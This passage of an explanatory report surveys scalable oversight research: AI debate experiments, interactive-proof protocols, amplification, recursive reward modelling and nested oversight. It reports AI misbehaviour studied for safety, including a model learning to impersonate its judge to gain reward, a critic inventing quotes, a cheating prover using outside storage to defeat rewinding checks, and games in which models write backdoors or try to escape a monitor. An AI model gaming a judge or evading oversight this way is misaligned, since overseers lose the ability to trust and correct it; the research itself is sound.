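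Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several protocols on 100 school maths questions, with a weak model as the judge. Stronger models argued for answers, and some of them had a calculator, which the judge lacked. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Consultancy, in which the judge talks to one model, did worse than rewarding agents for agreeing with the answer the judge gave alone, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. A single argument with no conversation, which resembles ordinary training on human ratings, did no better than the judge alone.

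Longer debates gave no clear benefit. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been too simple for extra rounds to matter, since the theory predicts gains only on harder problems. The test was also small, and the lying agents were models instructed to lie, so a system that had learned to deceive might do it better.

### When nothing is hidden

A common objection is that these early gains came from passing on facts the judge didn't have. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to maths, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

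Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its own solution, so no model had to argue for an answer it judged wrong. Another copy of the strong model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge was scored on how well it recognised right and wrong solutions, averaged over the two. For three of the five pairs of models, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with hearing only the solver. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. Debate made no measurable difference for the other two pairs.

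In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was involved, treating its objections as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test for both conditions before relying on debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later paper by the same team, adds a maths test and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Very weak judges may need a different method. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better when the AI systems worked through their disagreement together, while stronger judges did slightly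 better with debate.

The objection is less serious when the reviewer is short of time. A reviewer with ten minutes for a change that takes an hour and a half to read cannot see most of it, even though nobody is hiding it. This reviewer is in much the same position as the judges who couldn't read the story, so the experiments with hidden texts may be a better guide to code review than they first appear. The company would have to make sure that debaters could not fake evidence, but software can easily check that a quoted line appears in a change.

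### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind.

Rahman and colleagues tested this with claims about COVID-19, using 34 judges who held mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, an improvement of about seven percentage points in both groups, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). When a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, the judge ended up wrong about half of the time.

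*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 507 participants across several versions. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in at most 600 words in total. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Consultancy again made no significant difference.

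These judges did improve, but guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so they were still wrong far too often to approve anything important. Their new beliefs also didn't clearly carry over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant.

Irving and colleagues had suggested using several judges to reduce bias. In this experiment, a weighted vote raised the accuracy of groups from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when AI judges of the same kind discussed their answers, those in a correct minority abandoned the right answer more often than those in an incorrect minority adopted it. The opposite happened in mixed panels.

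AI judges also gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models knew much more about the topics than the human judges did, which left less room for improvement.

### Persuasive falsehoods

A more basic worry is that training an AI system to win debates teaches it to persuade people, whether or not it is right. Irving and colleagues concede that this sounds dangerous. They reply that debate gives the opponent a reason to expose misleading arguments, an incentive that ordinary training on human ratings lacks.

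Khan and colleagues found some support for this. They generated several arguments at each step and kept the one a model predicted would be most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more than the other side, whereas more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The study's AI judge may have exaggerated the contrast, since it believed consultants about 90% of the time, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. A follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a better-calibrated judge and found that training the debaters still raised its accuracy, by four percentage points.

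Style can still sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or repeated reminders of an early impression. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

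The study's design probably made the tricks more effective than they would be in a real debate. The researchers kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also left the opponent's statements unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent never pointed out the trick. A trained opponent might have done so, or might have learned to use the same tricks. Still, the result shows that the debate format alone doesn't protect a judge from these tricks.

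A more capable judge may help, though human judges will not improve as fast as AI judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that, in three of the four sets of questions tested, AI judges performed better as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters gained little.

### Judge models trained on human verdicts

Irving and colleagues suggested that a model could judge the debates that people don't have time to judge. People judge a sample of debates, developers train a judge model to predict their verdicts, and the model judges the rest. The judge model can be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Its verdicts can also serve as the reward for training the debaters, which may require far more debates than people could judge. Anthropic (2023) described a design in which developers instead train the judge on questions with known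 answers, so that it learns to be accurate rather than to copy human verdicts.

A judge model adds a new source of error. Suppose the software company's reviewers judge 19,200 debates and a model that agrees with them 95% of the time judges the other 80,800. The reviewers would have disagreed with about 4,040 of the model's verdicts. If the company trains the debaters on the model's verdicts, they will learn to make the kinds of argument that the model gets wrong. The 95% agreement rate, if measured before that training, would be out of date.

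The company can measure this by having people judge a random sample of the latest debates and comparing their verdicts with the model's. This would reveal new tricks that fool only the model, but not tricks that also fool people, since the verdicts would then agree.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well debate protects a judge model during training. A model called Alice solved competition-style maths problems, and a weaker model with fixed weights judged whether the answers were correct. In the debate version, Bob criticised each solution before the judge voted. If the judge sided with Alice in six of eight votes, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

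Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Alice had learned to add text that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of solutions contained it by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The difference between the peaks with and without Bob is small, but with Bob accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

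Bob found ways to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotes and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made up for part of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

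In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment found a similar benefit from criticism. Instead of training a model, the group sampled many answers to each question and selected the ones the judge liked best. On programming problems and formal proofs, this raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed the problem on programming and reduced it on proofs. On logic puzzles, selecting answers this way improved accuracy even without a critic. When the group also selected the most effective criticisms, the results did not clearly change, but the study used only 28 questions.

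A single criticism may therefore provide most of the benefit on problems like these. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable once the judge had seen the critic's opening statement, so a human judge would have even less to read. But all of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, and neither training nor selection used human verdicts. So the experiments don't show whether a judge model trained on human verdicts would learn to favor jargon and length, as people do.

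## How few human judgements can guarantee a correct answer?

The debate experiments measured how often judges got the answer right. Theorists have separately looked for guarantees of a correct answer and counted how many human judgements each guarantee requires. They treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers each short question from a program in a single step.

A task then becomes a computation that includes human judgements. Reviewing a long contract, for example, might take 10,000 judgements about individual passages, plus some bookkeeping to combine them into a verdict. An AI system can predict what people would say about each passage. The aim is to confirm the resulting verdict while asking people far fewer than 10,000 questions.

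### Completeness, soundness and black boxes

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. Here the prover is an AI system, and the verifier is a simple procedure that can ask people a few questions. The protocol is *complete* if the verifier accepts true claims from an honest prover. It is *sound* if the verifier almost always rejects false claims, whatever the prover does. Either property alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

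A single run can be fairly weak. If a false claim has a one-in-three chance of passing one run, its chance of passing ten independent runs is about one in 59,000.

In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that one prover is enough to convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class that debate also covers. Oversight can't use this theorem directly, because it requires an exact mathematical description of every step, and nobody has one for human judgement. Researchers therefore want results that *relativize*, meaning that they hold for any oracle. Shamir's theorem does not relativize. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes researchers at AISI who hold that a proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety.

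This requirement rules out a universal solution with one prover. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 10,000 of its passages are, and a dishonest prover conceals one bad passage. A verifier who asks people about 300 random passages has a 3% chance of finding it. One solution is to add a second AI system that can point to the bad passage. Another is to limit the guarantee to tasks whose outcome never depends on so few judgements.

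### One judgement, if an honest debater can check every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, add the second AI system. In its simplest form, their protocol has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the whole task and writes down every step, including what she predicts a person would say wherever the task calls for a judgement.
2. Bob checks her work and names one step that he says is wrong.
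3. The verifier examines only that step, and asks a person about it if it involves a judgement. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

A contract with ten million passages therefore needs at most one human judgement, the same as a contract with ten thousand. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it also limits the honest debater's work. The original debate theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In this protocol, an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

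The verifier also needs to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough for a computation with *s* steps. For a million steps that is 23 bits, of which 20 give the number of the step that Bob names and three give its result and its two inputs. This version of the theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters. Each bit is a single yes or no in a formal computation, so the figure doesn't translate into minutes of a person's time.

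People often disagree, so the 2023 paper also covers judgements that vary at random. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because she predicts that 75% of raters would see a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects, and the verifier puts the question to a group of raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

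The number of judgements needed grows with *K*², where *K* is the task's sensitivity, but not with the length of the task. A task has sensitivity *K* if shifting the chance of a "yes" to each question by at most one percentage point shifts the chance of a "yes" overall by less than *K* points. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this number a great deal, but companies can't use the current theorem to decide how many raters to hire.

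The protocol also requires Alice to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses how AI systems may reach answers by shortcuts that are much harder to spell out. Suppose a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person would take another 1,000. The full argument would have a million steps. If Alice expanded only the step that Bob disputed, she would write about 2,000.

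### Flaws that neither debater can find

Expanding only the disputed part worked in the debate about how many files handled customers' data, because Bob had counted the files and always knew which half of Alice's total was wrong. In other debates, he may not know which part is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

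Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice splits the possible values of the smaller factor into two halves and says that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but to tell which, he would have to find the factor, a problem so hard that a widely used form of encryption depends on it. He can only guess which half contains it, and it takes about 1,000 halvings to reach a single number. If he guesses wrong even once, that number is not a factor, and the judge sides with Alice.

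Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in a real debate, because Bob could explain that his test is much easier to verify than a search for factors. They found no similar reply for the physics problems. In their account, a debater builds an obfuscated argument by picking a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. After many rounds of this, a debater defending a wrong answer will have collected enough plausible falsehoods to support it.

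The judge then sees a long argument in which almost every step holds up. One debater says the whole argument can be trusted, and the other says there is a mistake somewhere. The judge would see much the same thing if the argument were honest and the critic dishonest. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or if it would take many errors to make its conclusion wrong.

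### Making Alice find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shifts the burden of finding the error from Bob, the estimator, to Alice, the prover. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains points in proportion to its size. If she was wrong, she loses points.

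Suppose that Alice offers four subclaims, of which one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, for an average of

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

The obfuscated argument earns her nothing, because she doesn't know where Bob's estimates are wrong either.

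An honest Alice who knows that her subclaims are true can beat a Bob who rates them too low. In each round, she chooses the subclaim he underrates most. The human judgement at the end will contradict him if he keeps giving low estimates, and switching to accurate ones will contradict his earlier estimates. The points at stake grow with each round, so catching him late makes up for her earlier losses.

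This works only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an *x* chance of error, the conclusion has at most a *ρx* chance of error, for some modest number *ρ*. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a critic would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to cancel the majority, so *ρ* is 4 whether there are 120 studies or 12,000. If a conclusion instead depends on every one of 120 steps being right, *ρ* is 120.

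The number of debates needed in training depends on stability. With four subclaims per round and five rounds, an argument has 4⁵, or 1,024, claims at the lowest level. If *ρ* is 2, training needs on the order of 2⁵, or 32, debates to get a useful signal about Alice's honesty. If all four subclaims have to be true each time, *ρ* is 4 and the number rises to 1,024, which is no better than choosing subclaims at random. The method is therefore poorly suited to long mathematical proofs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to software that checks every step.

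Bob can defeat an unstable argument even when Alice is right, so the protocol rejects some true claims. Instability doesn't let Alice get away with a falsehood, so this is the safer way to fail, but a company would lose good work.

The guarantee has other limits. It concerns average rewards over many questions, so it suits training better than a decision about one code change. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. The proof's bound on his effort also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the mistake.

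### Doing without an honest opponent

Both kinds of debate fail if Bob is dishonest or much less able than Alice. Chen and colleagues instead use a single prover and restrict the kind of task. They call a computation *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers never changes its result.

A prover who wants to pass off a false result then has to falsify more than a fraction *ε* of the answers. As with a random sample of code changes, the chance that *t* random checks miss every false one is less than

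(1 − *ε*)ᵗ ≈ e^(−*εt*)

With *ε* at 1% and 300 checks, the chance of missing a false claim is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the verifier catches one about 95% of the time. About 3/*ε* checks give the same confidence whether the task involves ten thousand judgements or ten million. Robustness guarantees that a few false answers cannot matter in such a task, but a few bad changes in a large batch could still be disastrous.

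The prover must fix all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could answer each checked question truthfully even though the full set of true answers would not support its claim. Once the answers are fixed, the rest of the task is a calculation on recorded data that needs no oracle, so standard proof methods can verify it. In Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol, the prover starts by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of all its answers.

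Guan and colleagues replace the fingerprint with *rewinding*. The verifier saves the AI model's state once the model has settled on its answers, asks about one of them, then restores the saved state and asks about another. Because the model answers each question from the same saved state, its reply to one cannot depend on the others, which has the same effect as writing all the answers down in advance. Barnes and Christiano had used a related idea against ambiguous statements, by letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that had no information about how the debate had continued.

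Rewinding also has the advantage of removing the need for cryptography, which rests on unproven assumptions that are now coming under closer scrutiny because of AI.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier built like the judge program in Irving and colleagues' digit debates. The task was to show the classifier many random six-pixel views of an image and report whether most of its answers were a particular digit, such as 7. The number of views ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to the classifier regardless of the number of views, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result.

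The number was so low because the task was extremely robust, in that changing the result typically meant changing about 30% of the answers. If *ε* were 1%, the same certainty would take about 2,800 queries.

The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but it provides little evidence about human oversight because no people took part and the researchers selected images with robust results. They also acknowledge that, for a plain majority vote, the verifier could have managed without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. A proof becomes useful when the task uses the answers in a more complicated way, or when later questions depend on earlier ones.

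### Which tasks survive a few wrong judgements?

The cost of a check depends heavily on *ε*. The table assumes that each human judgement takes ten minutes.

| Share of false answers the result can withstand (*ε*) | Checks for a 95% chance of catching a false claim | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 1.5 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

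The software company's 20 reviewers have 3,200 hours a month, enough to confirm 64 claims with *ε* at 1%. That is far too few for approving code changes one at a time. Confirming claims this way might be worthwhile for large claims that rest on thousands of judgements, such as the conclusion of a long research review.

Some claims about the company's 100,000 monthly changes are robust. If 3% of the changes are defective, a prover has to give false verdicts on more than 1,000 of them to support the claim that fewer than 2% are. But the claim that none of the changes is severely harmful can depend on a single verdict. For that claim, asking people about all 100,000 changes would take less work than the 300,000 checks in the table.

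Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, so a result that would change if a few of their answers changed doesn't mean much. This is persuasive for a review of many studies but less so for contracts, where a verdict that depends on one comma is fragile but can still be correct and important. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions.

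Chen and colleagues also suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. This guards against random slips, but it does not help when one judgement decides the outcome, because a dishonest prover can concentrate its false answers on that judgement. If three people judge each of the 100,000 changes, two false answers out of 300,000 are enough to hide a harmful change. That is one in 150,000, a smaller share than the one in 100,000 needed without repetition.

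Someone also has to know *ε* before choosing the number of checks. Guan and colleagues could calculate it exactly because their task was a simple vote. For a legal review or a research project, someone would probably have to guess it, and guessing too high would make the guarantee worthless.

### Are people consistent enough to be an oracle?

An oracle in these single-prover proofs always gives the same answer to the same question, but people don't. If reviewers misjudged 5% of the answers they checked, independently of one another, an honest prover would face about 15 apparent errors in 300 checks. A verifier who rejected any claim with a mismatch would then reject almost every true claim.

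The verifier could allow for reviewers' errors by accepting claims with about 5% mismatches. But a prover who falsified 1% of its answers would raise the expected mismatch rate only to 5.9%. Distinguishing 5.9% from 5% with 95% confidence would take about 7,000 checks instead of 300, and the company would need to know its reviewers' error rate fairly precisely.

Consistent mistakes are worse, because no number of checks reveals them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that these proofs treat human judgements as the definition of correctness. If most reviewers would miss a silent defect, a proof that relies on their judgement certifies the defective code. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can still work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

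*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead allows for human mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often people carry out the check incorrectly, and users must supply upper limits on both rates. Allowing for mistakes is more realistic, but it turns part of the mathematical problem into a measurement problem, which planted test items could help with.

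### Memory that survives the reset

Guan and colleagues state that soundness fails if a cheating prover has storage that rewinding doesn't reset. For example, a coding agent could save each question to a file on another server, read the file after the verifier restored the agent's state, and adjust its later answers to fit the earlier ones. A web service that records searches could serve the same purpose, and so could a person the model can consult.

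The verifier therefore has to control the machine that the model runs on, including its files, network connections and source of random numbers. This is feasible for a model that only returns text, but much harder for an agent whose job requires internet access. Restoring a large model before every question also takes time, which the theory does not count.

A company could often avoid the problem by having the prover hand over all its answers at the start. The company would rerun the calculation on those answers with its own computers, and people would check 300 of them at random. This needs the same number of human judgements and no reset. Fingerprints and rewinding save computing time and data transfer, so they are worth using only when the calculation is too large to rerun. In the digit test, the verifier's work became faster than evaluating the task directly only at about seven million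 views.

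## What is gained and lost when AI systems oversee one another in layers?

The software company could have AI overseers read all 100,000 changes, have other AI overseers condense their reports, and give a person only a final summary of a few pages. Layers can also help with work that people find too hard to judge alone, if an AI system they already trust helps them train a more capable one. In both cases, people depend on machine judgements, most of which they never see.

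### Training a model on answers from a person with helpers

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, a way to train a model to answer questions that are too big for one person. Each round has four steps:

1. A person receives a hard question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
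3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that final answer directly.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones.

One of the tests works like a game with 64 numbered seats and a rule that determines where the person in each seat moves next. Suppose the question is where someone in seat 5 will be after 32 moves. It can be split into where they will be after 16 moves and where someone starting from that seat will be after 16 more. A model that can already answer 16-move questions needs only this one split to learn 32-move questions. If it gets 99% of the 16-move questions right, both answers will be right about 98% of the time. The researchers did see accuracy fall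 slightly with each added level of splitting.

Across five tasks of this kind, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions and combine answers, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program split the questions, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems.

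Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a task among copies of a model only has to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from their combined work. They give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Copies of the model could estimate the costs and work out which passengers each design would serve badly, while a person decides how much each consideration matters.

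*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes combining this training with oversight of the model. The model is trained to imitate a person it assists. Each time this imitation target changes, the person also inspects the model with the model's help.

### Helping people judge, and AI critics

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related method in which people judge finished work instead of assembling an answer. In ordinary reward modelling, a model learns from people's ratings how to score outputs, and developers use the scores to train an AI agent. In *recursive reward modelling*, the first agent learns from people's unaided ratings and then helps them rate a second agent's work. The second agent helps them rate a third, and so on.

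Suppose developers want to train an agent to write fantasy novels. People would take too long to read a whole novel for every rating, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. These jobs are each easier than writing a novel, and people can train agents to do them first.

The method assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues note that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may take as much work as finding it. Asking for an explanation usually solves the problem. An AI overseer at the software company should therefore give reasons for approving a change, because a reviewer who sees only "approve" has to check the change itself.

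The ratings also have to cover everything that matters. If nobody rates whether the code protects customers' data, training could weaken that protection. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to assess and another point out what the list omits.

The second agent is an *AI critic*, a system that looks for faults so that a person can judge better. Anthropic's audit of the bugs behind past incidents found that an automated review would have caught about a third of them, all of which had passed the checks in place at the time. That rate gives a rough idea of how much a critic might add in the experiment with silent defects, where people fixed 39%. If a critic caught a third of the remaining 61%, the total would rise to about 59%.

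That estimate combines two very different sets of bugs and assumes that people keep looking as hard as before. If the critic made them careless, some of the gain would disappear, and all of it would disappear if the rate at which they found bugs themselves fell below about 9%. People would also have to check what the critic reported. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics helped AI judges that examined their objections, but not those that treated them as testimony.

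Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next. If developers could keep the errors small, they might be able to trust each agent in turn, as in a proof by induction, where the first case is true and each case guarantees the next. *AI Alignment* describes two ways this could fail. The reward model might learn the wrong thing from the feedback, or people might miss deceptive behaviour in the agent or the reward model.

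### Summarising a book without reading it

OpenAI tried combining these ideas in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. The model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, but the training books averaged more than 100,000.

A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then condensed the summaries, 10 to 13 at a time, into about 20 that each covered more of the book, and repeated the process until it had a single summary of the whole book. People trained it by writing summaries or choosing the better of two. They saw only the text the model had to condense, which at higher levels consisted of other summaries.

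A person took more than 13 hours to read and summarise a whole book, over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks. In the time people spent producing 100,000 pieces of feedback, they could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

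Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the individual steps, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final text. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A higher-level summary could repeat that mistake and still be faithful to its input, just as an AI overseer could accurately summarize a false report.

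The human feedback became less reliable at higher levels too. People agreed less about which of two new summaries was better when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This may partly explain why training on every level worked no better than training on the opening section of each book. The last model trained on every level was worse than an earlier one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

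Wu and colleagues think that letting people look back at the original text might have reduced these errors. The layers make this fairly easy, since a person can trace a suspicious statement down to the passage it came from. But tracing doesn't help with something that was left out of the summaries. A novel may build up resentment between two characters through details that are each too small to mention, and several code changes could each look harmless but together create a security hole.

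Current models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody needs to summarise one this way any more. A month of the software company's changes would probably still need dividing up.

### How many warnings reach the top?

Suppose each overseer at the company condenses ten reports into one, and each layer passes on any given warning with probability 0.9. The first four layers are AI overseers and the fifth is a person.

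| Layer | Summaries written | Changes behind each summary | Defective changes behind each summary | Warnings that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 81% |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 73% |
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 66% |
| 5 (person) | 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 59% |

The system produces 11,111 summaries, and the person reads only ten. On average, the final report would mention about six of the ten severely harmful changes. Reading 2% of the changes at random would find only 0.2 of them on average, so layers could work much better even with these losses.

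The estimate of six is probably optimistic. Each report in the fourth layer covers about 100 defective changes, and its writer has to decide which ones to include. The estimate also depends on losses being independent. If all the AI overseers regard the same kind of security hole as routine, the final report may mention none of the ten.

If each overseer could condense 100 reports, only three layers would be needed, and 73% of warnings would survive at the same pass rate. Overseers would presumably omit more when condensing more reports, but more warnings would still survive than in the original arrangement as long as each layer passed on at least 84% of them.

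People could also check all 110 summaries in the third and fourth layers against their sources, which would mean reading about 1,100 reports. If reviewers restored every warning lost in those two layers, 73% of warnings would survive instead of 59%. Checking 110 summaries in the first layer would cover only about 1% of that layer's summaries.

First-layer overseers could also send warnings straight to reviewers, so that warnings about 90% of the defective changes arrive. The number of false alarms is then the limit. If the overseers also flag 1% of the sound changes, reviewers receive 1,890 changes in total, just within their capacity of 2,000. If they flag 2% of the sound changes, the total rises to 2,880, which exceeds that capacity.

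### Chains of increasingly capable models

In *nested oversight*, people start with a model they trust and use it to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, they trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next. They hope that many small steps are safer than one large one.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates when this works by having language models play games against each other. One side plays the overseer and the other tries to get past it. Each model gets separate scores for the two roles on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rank themselves. If the overseen model's score is *D* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

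1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

so a gap of 400 points leaves it with a chance of one in eleven. The researchers measured general ability with another Elo score, from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They then estimated how much each role's score rises with general ability.

A chain succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. The table shows an invented case in which the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. Each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's score in both roles.

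| Overseer's advantage against an equally capable model | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% |

For example, if overseers have a 400-point advantage and there are two steps, each overseer faces a model 400 points more capable. Each step then succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. If overseers have no advantage, extra steps only add chances to fail.

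The study applied this method to four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player secretly eliminating them. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Backdoor Code, an overseer inspects a program for hidden malicious behaviour. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company, while another model narrates the story and decides who won.

| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points in general ability |
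|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These figures already assume the best number of steps for each game. Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other games' success rates, but only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. Success becomes even less likely as the gap widens.

These results don't predict how well real oversight would work. The researchers fitted lines to the results of single games and multiplied the probabilities instead of running complete chains, but a failure at one step could make failure at the next more likely. They also told the models to deceive, and a model that had learned deception in training might behave differently. Above all, the next step in a chain depends on the stronger model being trustworthy, and an overseer doesn't make it trustworthy by winning a game.

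The comparison between roles is more useful than the percentages. In Mafia, greater general ability improved overseers more than the player they were trying to catch. In Backdoor Code, it improved the overseen models more, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot. A company could run similar tests on its own tasks and avoid long chains of oversight wherever the overseen models improve faster.

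The risk of failure also accumulates as developers build more chains. If each chain has a 1% chance of failing, any failure is permanent, and developers need a new chain every month, they are more likely than not to have had a failure after 69 months.

### Judgements that remain after the splitting

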